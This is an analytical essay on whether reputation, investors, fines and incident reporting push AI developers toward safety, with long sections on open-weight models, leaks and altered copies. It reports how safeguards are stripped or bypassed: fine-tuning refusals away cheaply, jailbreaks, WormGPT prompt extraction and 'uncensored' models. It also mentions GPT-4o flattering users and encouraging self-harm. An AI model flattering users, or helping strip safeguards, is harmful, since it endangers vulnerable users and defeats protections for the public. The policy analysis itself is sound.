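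Even when the company is known, the law may protect it. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so victims bear most of the loss. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud incidents, which is surprising given how much measurable financial damage fraud does. They seem to be catching up. When a company hadn't warned about fraud before an incident, it did so in its next report 25% of the time, compared with 9% for all types of risk.

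### Harms too small or too large for the company

A harm can be devastating for the person who suffers it but very small relative to the responsible company's income. Amazon had warned in advance about the type of risk involved in only 8 of its 150 AI incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72, even when their systems had injured workers or failed customers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that no single incident is material at companies this large, because a reasonable investor judges a risk against the whole company.

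SEC rules make a similar allowance for size. A company may generally leave a lawsuit for damages out of its list of legal proceedings if the amount is less than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. For Alphabet at the end of 2024, the threshold was about $16 billion, more than ten times the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Closely related lawsuits count together, though, and accounting rules may require some mention of a smaller case.

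A cost that investors would ignore can still influence a company. Even a very rich company gains by spending $1 million to avoid a loss of $2 million, and a product manager whose budget pays for the loss may care about it very much. But investors won't press for a change, and senior managers have little reason to look into the matter. If a company causes 10,000 harms that cost it $2,000 each, it loses only $20 million, even if each victim loses far more than $2,000.

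The opposite problem arises when a harm is so large that the company couldn't pay for it. Shavell called such a company judgment proof. The incident databases contain no AI disaster of this size, so the evidence comes from other industries. Just before the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was a listed company worth roughly ¥3.5 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning at ¥21.5 trillion, about six times as much. The state took control of the company and financed much of the bill, and customers of other power companies are also helping to repay it.

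In 2008 the owner's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company asked for further study instead of building a higher sea wall. Limited liability can't fully explain this decision, since ¥3.5 trillion was already a great deal to lose, and managers may not have believed the calculation. But shareholders stood to bear at most about a sixth of the damage, so even a company that believed the calculation would have undervalued the wall.

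Investors with shares in many companies have somewhat better incentives. If an AI system caused a pandemic or a banking collapse, someone with a broad index fund would lose money on almost every company in it, not just the developer. In principle, such investors should want every developer to take more care than its own share price justifies. But they would have to organise and press managers to do so, and each owns only a tiny part of any one company.

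### When it is costly to look

In the examples so far, the company knew about the harm or could have read about it in the news. But many risks come to light only if the developer looks for them, and fear of bad publicity can discourage it from looking.

Suppose a developer can run a $1 million test on a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If it skips the test, a flaw will cost it $30 million on average, so its expected loss is $3 million. If it runs the test, it can fix any flaw it finds for $5 million, so testing costs $1.5 million on average and is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose that news of a flaw found in testing would also leak and cost the company $20 million in lost business and lawsuits, although nobody had yet been hurt. Testing would then cost $3.5 million on average, so the company would do better to skip it. If the flaw would cost society $100 million, skipping the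 test creates an expected harm of $10 million.

Concern for reputation encourages care here only if causing harm damages a company's reputation more than disclosing flaws does. If one developer reports a dangerous flaw in its own system and a rival reports nothing, a customer may choose the rival, even if the rival never looked for flaws.

Yahoo's behaviour suggests that companies are tempted to hide harm. In late 2014, its security staff learned within days of a break-in that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users, but the company didn't tell the public until September 2016. Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's main business, cut its price by $350 million after that breach and an even larger one came to light. The SEC's penalty for the delay was $35 million. An executive who had expected both figures and saw a fair chance of keeping the secret would have had a financial reason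 to try, because the penalty was only a tenth of the price cut.

American securities law gives companies a further reason to say little. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, investors generally can't sue a company merely for leaving something out, although the SEC can still act. Misleading statements are riskier. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already happened.

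A company may also keep safety evidence secret to protect its position against competitors. Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

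A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

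None of this shows that Anthropic was hiding a harm. It let METR publish some uncomfortable findings. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the redacted material really would help rivals move faster, publishing it might also make the industry more dangerous. But outsiders can't check this, and a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. Byrne's request would help to tell the two motives apart, because a confidential copy wouldn't help rivals unless someone leaked it.

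Anthropic also faced this criticism only because it had given an evaluator access. A developer that refuses outside assessments has no redactions to defend and gets no letters from Parliament about them.

### Fines and compulsory reporting

Supporters of financial pressure could reply that governments can turn most of these harms into company costs, as Illinois has done for one of them. Few Facebook users would have noticed any loss when the site stored a template of their face, but state law lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving a loss. Meta agreed to pay $650 million, and it shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved the settlement.

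European law permits much larger penalties. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual revenue for prohibited practices, and the Digital Services Act allows up to 6% for very large online platforms. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, the maximum fines would be $28 billion and $24 billion, which investors would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues expect companies facing such fines to manage the risk internally and disclose it.

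The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and covers risks to elections and public debate. Yet since 2024, companies have not disclosed the type of risk in 96% of harms to society. They may think a large fine is too unlikely to mention. A regulator also has to prove that a particular company broke a rule, which is difficult when disinformation has many sources.

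Fines work only if authorities hear about the harm, so many reformers also want compulsory reporting. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. Some evidence suggests that showing investors safety records changes companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines in which injuries fell after owners had to include safety records in their financial filings, even though those records were already public.

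Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose something similar for AI. Since 2023, companies have had to report a material cyberattack to the SEC within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the proposal would add an equivalent requirement for AI incidents. It would also reverse changes made in 2012 that let large private firms such as OpenAI avoid public reporting. The SEC has so far declined to write rules specific to AI. Because companies would have to report only material incidents, the proposal would cover an incident like Cruise's but probably not a harm like the Turkish newspapers' loss of traffic.

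A reporting system outside financial regulation could use a different test. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reports to an independent body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, which companies have even less reason to publicise. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by The Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database of AI incidents, and compares the database with the government's records of aviation incidents and faulty medical devices.

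Whoever runs such a system will have to decide whether to punish the companies that report. If every report can lead to a fine, developers again have a reason not to look for flaws. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. The same policy would make AI developers more willing to search for flaws, but it would also remove part of the penalty that is supposed to make them careful.

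## What is left of the pressure once anyone can download the model?

A company can report only the incidents it hears about, and the developer of an open-weight model hears about few of them. When someone writes a fraudulent email with ChatGPT, OpenAI has a record of the conversation. If the same person uses gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, they can do it entirely on a computer that OpenAI has no access to. OpenAI still has a reputation, investors and business customers to lose, but the harm is much less likely to affect any of them.

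### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model for abuse or close abusers' accounts. Anthropic could disrupt the Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack of 2025 because the attackers used its own service. If they had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no record of the attack to detect or disclose. This lack of records protects the developer's reputation as well as the attacker.

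The developer also can't take a bad model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. People were downloading its larger version more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could publish an improved version, but nobody would have to switch to it, and a criminal might well prefer the old one.

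Most uses of a downloaded model earn the developer nothing. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they use Chinese open-weight models but have paid the developers nothing and have no agreement with them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). In Klein and Leffler's theory, sellers stay careful to protect their continuing profit, and free use removes much of that profit. If Alibaba's Qwen models gave Airbnb's guests bad answers, Airbnb could switch to another model, and Alibaba would lose no fee. Alibaba might still lose cloud computing business, since a popular free model can attract customers to it, but that loss would be less directly tied to the bad answers than a cancelled contract would be.

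Finally, harm done with an open-weight model is hard to trace to its developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, describes how a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it. Outsiders are presumably less likely to identify the model inside a tool that criminals share privately than inside Cursor, a legitimate product with many expert users.

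### How much harm comes from open models?

Nobody has a good estimate of what share of synthetic child sexual abuse material is made with modified open-weight image models. Casper and colleagues report that these models have become the most common tools for making it, but they don't give a percentage. The claim is plausible, because offenders have reason to avoid a service that keeps records. To work out the share, researchers would need a representative sample of such images, including those that nobody has found, and a reliable way to tell which program made each one.

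The Grok scandal shows how much attribution matters. Governments on three continents could act against Grok within weeks because it had posted the images on X under its own name. No developer of an open image model seems to have faced investigations on that scale, even though researchers had identified these models as the usual tools for making such images before the scandal began.

Even less is known about fraud. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that were being sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. It got them to reveal their instructions and concluded that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's Grok, through xAI's own service. Someone who received a fraudulent email from either chatbot could not have told which model had produced it. For the same reason, the incident records can't settle the question,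 because some of the misuse incidents with no named developer probably involved closed models.

Investigators can sometimes identify the model used in a serious attack. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But the victims had no dealings with DeepSeek, so the theory predicts only a small reputational loss.

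### Deciding once

A developer can do little about a model once its weights are public, so reputation affects the developer's behaviour mainly when it decides whether to release them and how much to test the model first. Those decisions deserve far more care than the launch of a closed model.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm in every month of use. A closed developer repairs the flaw after a month, so the expected harm is $5 million. An open developer can't repair the downloaded copies, which people go on using for two years, so the expected harm is $120 million. Extra testing that halved the chance of a flaw would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm from the closed model and $60 million from the open one. If the closed developer has to pay for all the harm, the testing is worth $2.5 million to it. If the open developer has to pay for only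 2% of the harm, the testing is worth $1.2 million to it. The open developer then has about half the incentive to do the extra testing, even though its testing would prevent 24 times as much harm.

However, everyone knows which company published the weights, and outsiders start testing a prominent model within hours of its release. A developer that expects to be embarrassed in the first week has a reason to test beforehand, even if nobody will ever trace a particular fraud to its model.

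OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the best-documented case. In July 2025, days before the planned launch, Sam Altman postponed it for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, made the same point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

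OpenAI's researchers also tested what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could turn gpt-oss into (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained a version of the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. This version generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for "High" risk. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold too, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

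Wallace and colleagues then asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the specially trained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model. The true advantage was probably smaller, because Wallace and colleagues hadn't given any rival model the same training.

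This is fairly strong evidence that irreversibility made OpenAI more careful. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. It is weaker evidence that reputation mattered, since the researchers may simply have wanted to avoid helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it had commercial reasons to release an open model while Chinese ones were spreading quickly.

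If every developer compares its model only with those already available, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores four points higher than the previous one. Each could truthfully say that its release changed little, but the last model would score 40 points higher than the model available at the start.

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, five of which came from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after it was deliberately retrained for harm. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist such changes, releasing it in stages, or marking it so that copies could be traced. Six mentioned filtering dangerous or unsuitable material from the training data, some in no more than three sentences.

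A developer may take precautions without reporting them, and some of these models were probably too weak to need the most elaborate tests. But Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM are among the best-known companies in the world. If reputation put strong pressure on developers when they release a model, these companies would have good reason to publicise such precautions.

### Meta's best models

Meta is a good test because it used to be the leading American advocate of open release. It began publishing its Llama models in 2023 and let outside developers modify them. By August 2025 it had delayed the largest Llama model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep some future models closed, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Its 2026 releases included both open and closed models.

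| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed at launch |
| August | Muse Glimmer, for laptops | Open |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch, with no decision announced on opening them |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark in April, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Muse family would also include new open-source models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). In August Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Meta announced the open release two months later (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).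 By then it had a better model, Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping it closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

In October, Meta openly released the model that had been its best in August. AI Frontiers observed the same pattern at OpenAI, which released gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5. A company that withheld models to keep an advantage over competitors would release more capable ones whenever it had a better model to sell, while one that feared causing harm would stop at some level of danger. But a safety-minded developer might also delay open release. Running a model as a closed service first lets the developer see how people misuse it before making a decision it can't reverse, and Casper and colleagues recommend staged release for this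 reason.

Commercial pressure also pushed Meta towards openness. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models lagged behind those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors that it could compete. In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed the best open models in the world. A public company with this strategy can lose standing with investors and programmers by withholding a model, as well as by releasing a dangerous one.

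Developers who publish a model's weights still have some legal duties. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks even if the weights are open. A regulator can enforce this without tracing any particular harm, because it already knows who released the model.

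### Chinese developers

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year, according to the House report as summarised by Bot Mutiny. Some of their developers are public companies. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Bad news could therefore lower their share prices, but both companies answer to different customers and authorities from their American competitors.

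China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and are strict about political content. They give Alibaba a strong reason to worry about what a chatbot tells people there about the Communist Party, but hardly any reason to worry about fraud victims abroad. State money may also soften the effect of lost business. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The US government has already used some of its power over Zhipu by putting it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.

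The technical reports are consistent with weaker pressure. All five American developers in the sample mentioned filtering their training data for safety. Alibaba was the only one of the four Chinese developers to do so, and South Korea's LG did not. Ten reports are too few to separate the effect of national pressures from differences in documentation habits.

Zhipu's newest model is a more worrying case. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations five months earlier because of its hacking ability, while Zhipu published its model's weights for anyone to download. If the assessment is right, the two companies made opposite decisions about similarly dangerous models. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US government's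 standards institute also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. Zhipu may have thought the model would help defenders more than attackers. Even so, the prospect of bad publicity and a lower share price didn't stop the release.

When American businesses use Chinese models, most of the remaining pressure falls on those businesses. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customised version of Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Guests who get bad answers will blame Airbnb, so the company has a good reason to test the model thoroughly for customer service, but no such reason to care whether criminals can use the same free model for fraud.

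A deployer can also change suppliers. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families on a significant scale, and told the committees that it could stop using most of them almost immediately. Replacing one embedded in a larger system might take six months. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that businesses will use this freedom to demand safety. He expects them to ignore security to save money up front (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

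The two Republican chairmen who produced the report in November recommended several measures that would restore some of the missing pressure. An "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would make harm easier to trace. If Chinese models were barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, their developers would lose users but not much revenue, because many of those users pay nothing. But the chairmen were mainly worried about national security and dependence on China, and their proposals wouldn't make an American open-weight model safer. When lawmakers asked DoorDash for information in the summer, Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-controlled newspaper Global Times, called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

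### Do open models refuse less?

If developers of open-weight models feel less pressure, their models might refuse fewer harmful requests. *The Safety Divide*, a study by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, compared 17 open-weight models with two closed ones from OpenAI. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts included requests for arguments that the Holocaust didn't happen, instructions on making explosives, and the addresses of all the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. The open models gave harmful answers to the synagogue request 44% of the time, and to a request about untraceable guns and silencers 68% of the time.

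ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score out of 100. GPT-4o, a closed model, scored 94. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84, the highest of the open-weight models in the main results, and Google's open-weight Gemma-3 came last with 57. But GPT-5, a newer closed model, scored 75, lower than Phi-4. OpenAI's small gpt-oss model scored 99 because it refused almost everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results.

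The scores vary so much within each group that openness explains only part of the difference. They are also rough, because the researchers detected harmful content partly by searching for words such as "weapon" and "racist". An answer that explained why a prompt was racist could therefore count against a model, although people reviewed some of the responses. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial, safer answers where GPT-4o would have refused, and this may have lowered its score without making it more dangerous. Several of the open models were also small, and one DeepSeek model gave partly nonsensical answers.

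Google's last place is some evidence against the idea that reputation makes companies careful at release. Despite the reputational risk Jeff Dean had described, Google's open model, Gemma, did worse in this test than those of companies with much less to lose. Perhaps Google expected businesses to add their own safeguards to Gemma, or thought journalists would pay more attention to Gemini.

A US government evaluation suggests that a model's developer may matter more than whether its weights are open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that one of DeepSeek's open-weight models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common way to bypass safeguards. American reference models complied with 8%, and the American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. The US government sees DeepSeek as a rival, but the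 gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

More recent evidence shows the limits of such comparisons: a high refusal rate at release mainly protects against people who use the model unmodified. In its original form, Zhipu's newest model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, which would look respectable for a closed model. According to the House report, someone could cut that rate to 3–6% for about $4,400.

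### Compared with what?

Defenders of open release object that much of this harm would happen anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for assessing marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They start with a specific threat, then ask how common it is without open models, how well existing defences deal with it, how much open models add to it, and how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. They found that most earlier studies of misuse hadn't answered all of these questions.

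This could greatly reduce how much care society should want from an open developer. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds a month with an open-weight model, and would commit 900 of them with other tools if the model didn't exist. The developer's decision to publish then causes 100 frauds a month, not 1,000. If that number were close to zero, publishing the model would do little damage, so it wouldn't matter much that the developer escapes blame for the fraud.

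How much risk a downloadable model adds depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues thought that the open models of the time added little to the risk of automated hacking but considerably to the problem of sexual images of real people made without their consent. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, and that there was little evidence that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk. The assessments of Zhipu's model have made that argument out of date for hacking, because a downloadable model that hacks about as well as Mythos Preview lets people without access to Mythos Preview do a good deal more than they could before.

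Open release can also improve safety. Outsiders can look inside an open-weight model, test it as often as they like and publish what they find, without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research made possible by the release of DeepSeek's R1. In the spending model, this raises the chance that a flaw becomes known, but open release also lowers the chance that anyone traces a harm to the developer. The benefit is smaller than it would be for a closed model because the developer can't install a repair on other people's computers. CSET adds that people who discover a weakness can exploit it as well as fix it.

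Other companies and authorities can also prevent harm. AI Frontiers points out that banks can block suspicious payments, social networks can remove fake posts, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that governments should regulate harmful uses, as they do with computers and other general-purpose tools, and hold the people behind them liable. He also warned that confining the full versions of powerful models to a few companies would give those companies dangerous power over everyone else. Legal penalties for users can deter a business from deploying a model carelessly, but they are much less effective against a fraudster whom nobody can identify or whose government won't extradite him.

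Many open developers have brands and business customers to protect. IBM, which sells mostly to large organisations, was the only one of the ten developers to devote a whole section of its technical report to filtering its data, as the theory would predict. Microsoft's Phi-4 did well in ADL's test. Such customers want a model that is reliable and doesn't embarrass them, so IBM and Microsoft have good reason to make their open models behave well in ordinary use. They have less reason to make the models hard to misuse, because a bank that runs an IBM model on its own computers isn't harmed when a stranger uses another copy to write threats.

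### The argument in Washington

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026 that the two leading closed developers were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and pressing for more scrutiny of them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the developer of an open model can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI, which has an open model of its own, described openness as part of "democratizing access" but wanted it to happen within a national framework, which it hadn't spelled out.

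Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. The two companies stand to gain if businesses like Airbnb can no longer choose a free model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

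Amodei may be right whatever the companies' motives. Altman said the same thing about OpenAI's own model a year earlier, as a reason to delay a product he wanted to release. Supporters of open models mostly agree, but they think it is good that no single company controls who uses a model. The companies' self-interest matters more when choosing a remedy. Requiring independent tests before any powerful model is released would address the danger, but a rule that only open developers would find hard to meet would mostly protect closed developers.

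We can judge the companies' sincerity partly by the rules they accept for themselves. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. The version Anthropic endorsed would expose it to new legal penalties, which is some evidence that the company wants more than an advantage over open competitors. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford regular tests much more easily than a start-up can.

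Free models also affect how careful closed developers are. A free alternative limits how much OpenAI or Anthropic can charge above cost, and with less profit to protect, they have less reason to spend money on safety. But a company that can't compete with a free product on price has to offer something else, and some business customers will pay for a supplier that monitors its models, fixes them and provides support when something goes wrong.

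## Who answers for a model that was leaked or altered by someone else?

A company can consider its reputation before it publishes a model's weights, but it gets no such chance when a stranger leaks them or removes the safeguards from a model it published long ago. The stranger usually has little money or reputation to lose, and lawmakers have only partly settled who should pay for the harm.

### How LLaMA got out

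Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody leaked them through the anonymous message board 4chan, and anyone could download the full model. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the ones that people already had.

The most visible consequence for Meta was political. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, reproduces a letter of 6 June in which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also asked what risk assessments Meta had carried out and whether it would change its policies.

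Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. A week later, VentureBeat wrote that Meta was reportedly planning to make its model commercially available. In July, Meta published Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free.

The leak cost Meta no sales, because it wasn't selling LLaMA, and the company may even have gained. In a memo that became public in May 2023, a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner, because programmers around the world were improving its model without pay. Meta's share price is little help in judging the leak's effect, because much of its near-tripling in 2023 came from cost cuts and a recovery in advertising.

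*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would obey Meta's licence. For example, a Stanford team had trained a version of LLaMA to follow instructions but held back the weights while it consulted Meta.

Developers can sometimes trace a leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a copy's source. A watermark may discourage future leaks, but it doesn't recover the leaked model. The leak did no obvious financial damage to Mistral, which raised about €600 million five months later.

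### Security failures in 2025 and 2026

The best-known security failures at American AI developers in the past two years did not expose model weights. On 30 September 2026 someone at OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. The company fired an engineer, whom the FBI arrested in October. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The charge concerns the interception of conversations (Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*).

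In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a group had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model without permission since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had given the model to only about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The group could use the model but wasn't reported to have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

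Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The company separately accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. A firm that trains its own model on Claude's answers can copy some of those abilities without having Claude's weights, and can leave out the safeguards.

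None of this proves that the weights of the leading models are safe, because a competent thief would keep quiet about a theft and the developer might too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees in April, but the public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

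### What the fear of a leak can achieve

A developer that sells access to a closed model has a reason to guard the weights, because anyone who obtains them can offer the same service. That risk can motivate the developer to protect the weights only before they leak. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2024 that if AI systems quickly become much more capable, protecting their weights well enough will require investment starting immediately.

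How much a developer will invest in security depends on what it expects a thief to do with the model. Suppose that a $50 million security programme would reduce the chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If the thief would publish the weights and cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales, the programme would save the developer $100 million on average and be worth buying. But if the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service that would secretly use the model to attack power stations, the developer might lose only $200 million, so the programme would be worth $10 million to it. A developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy the programme, even if the attacks would do $5 billion of damage to others and preventing them was therefore worth at least $250 million to society on average.

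Once a model's weights have leaked, the developer's fear of further losses does little to protect people, because the developer has no more control over the copies than if it had published them deliberately. It can still help the police and warn likely victims. Customers and investors may also see the developer as a victim of crime, which would limit the damage to its reputation.

### Altered copies and who makes them

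Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, often cheaply. Some people do this for harmless reasons. For example, a novelist may want help with a violent scene, or a security specialist may want to test a company's defences. Others want help with fraud or abuse.

Several studies have counted the altered language models on Hugging Face, including *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026). On Civitai, a separate website, people share versions of image models trained to draw particular subjects or styles. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models there that their makers had labelled "Celebrity". Almost all were meant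 to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person.

| Study | Period | Altered models | Downloads | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million | Not given |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | 43 million | 1,303 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not given | At least 1,055 that altered models |
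| Hawkins and colleagues (images of real people) | November 2022 to December 2024 | 34,439 | 15 million | 2,804 |

The figure of 179 million is the number of models multiplied by their average of 15,461 downloads. It is four times Sokhansanj's total, mainly because different search methods find different altered models, and a few very popular models can dominate an average. One person may also download the same model repeatedly, so downloads don't measure the number of users. When Sokhansanj collected his data, a single ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38 million downloads, about as many as he counted for all the altered models combined.

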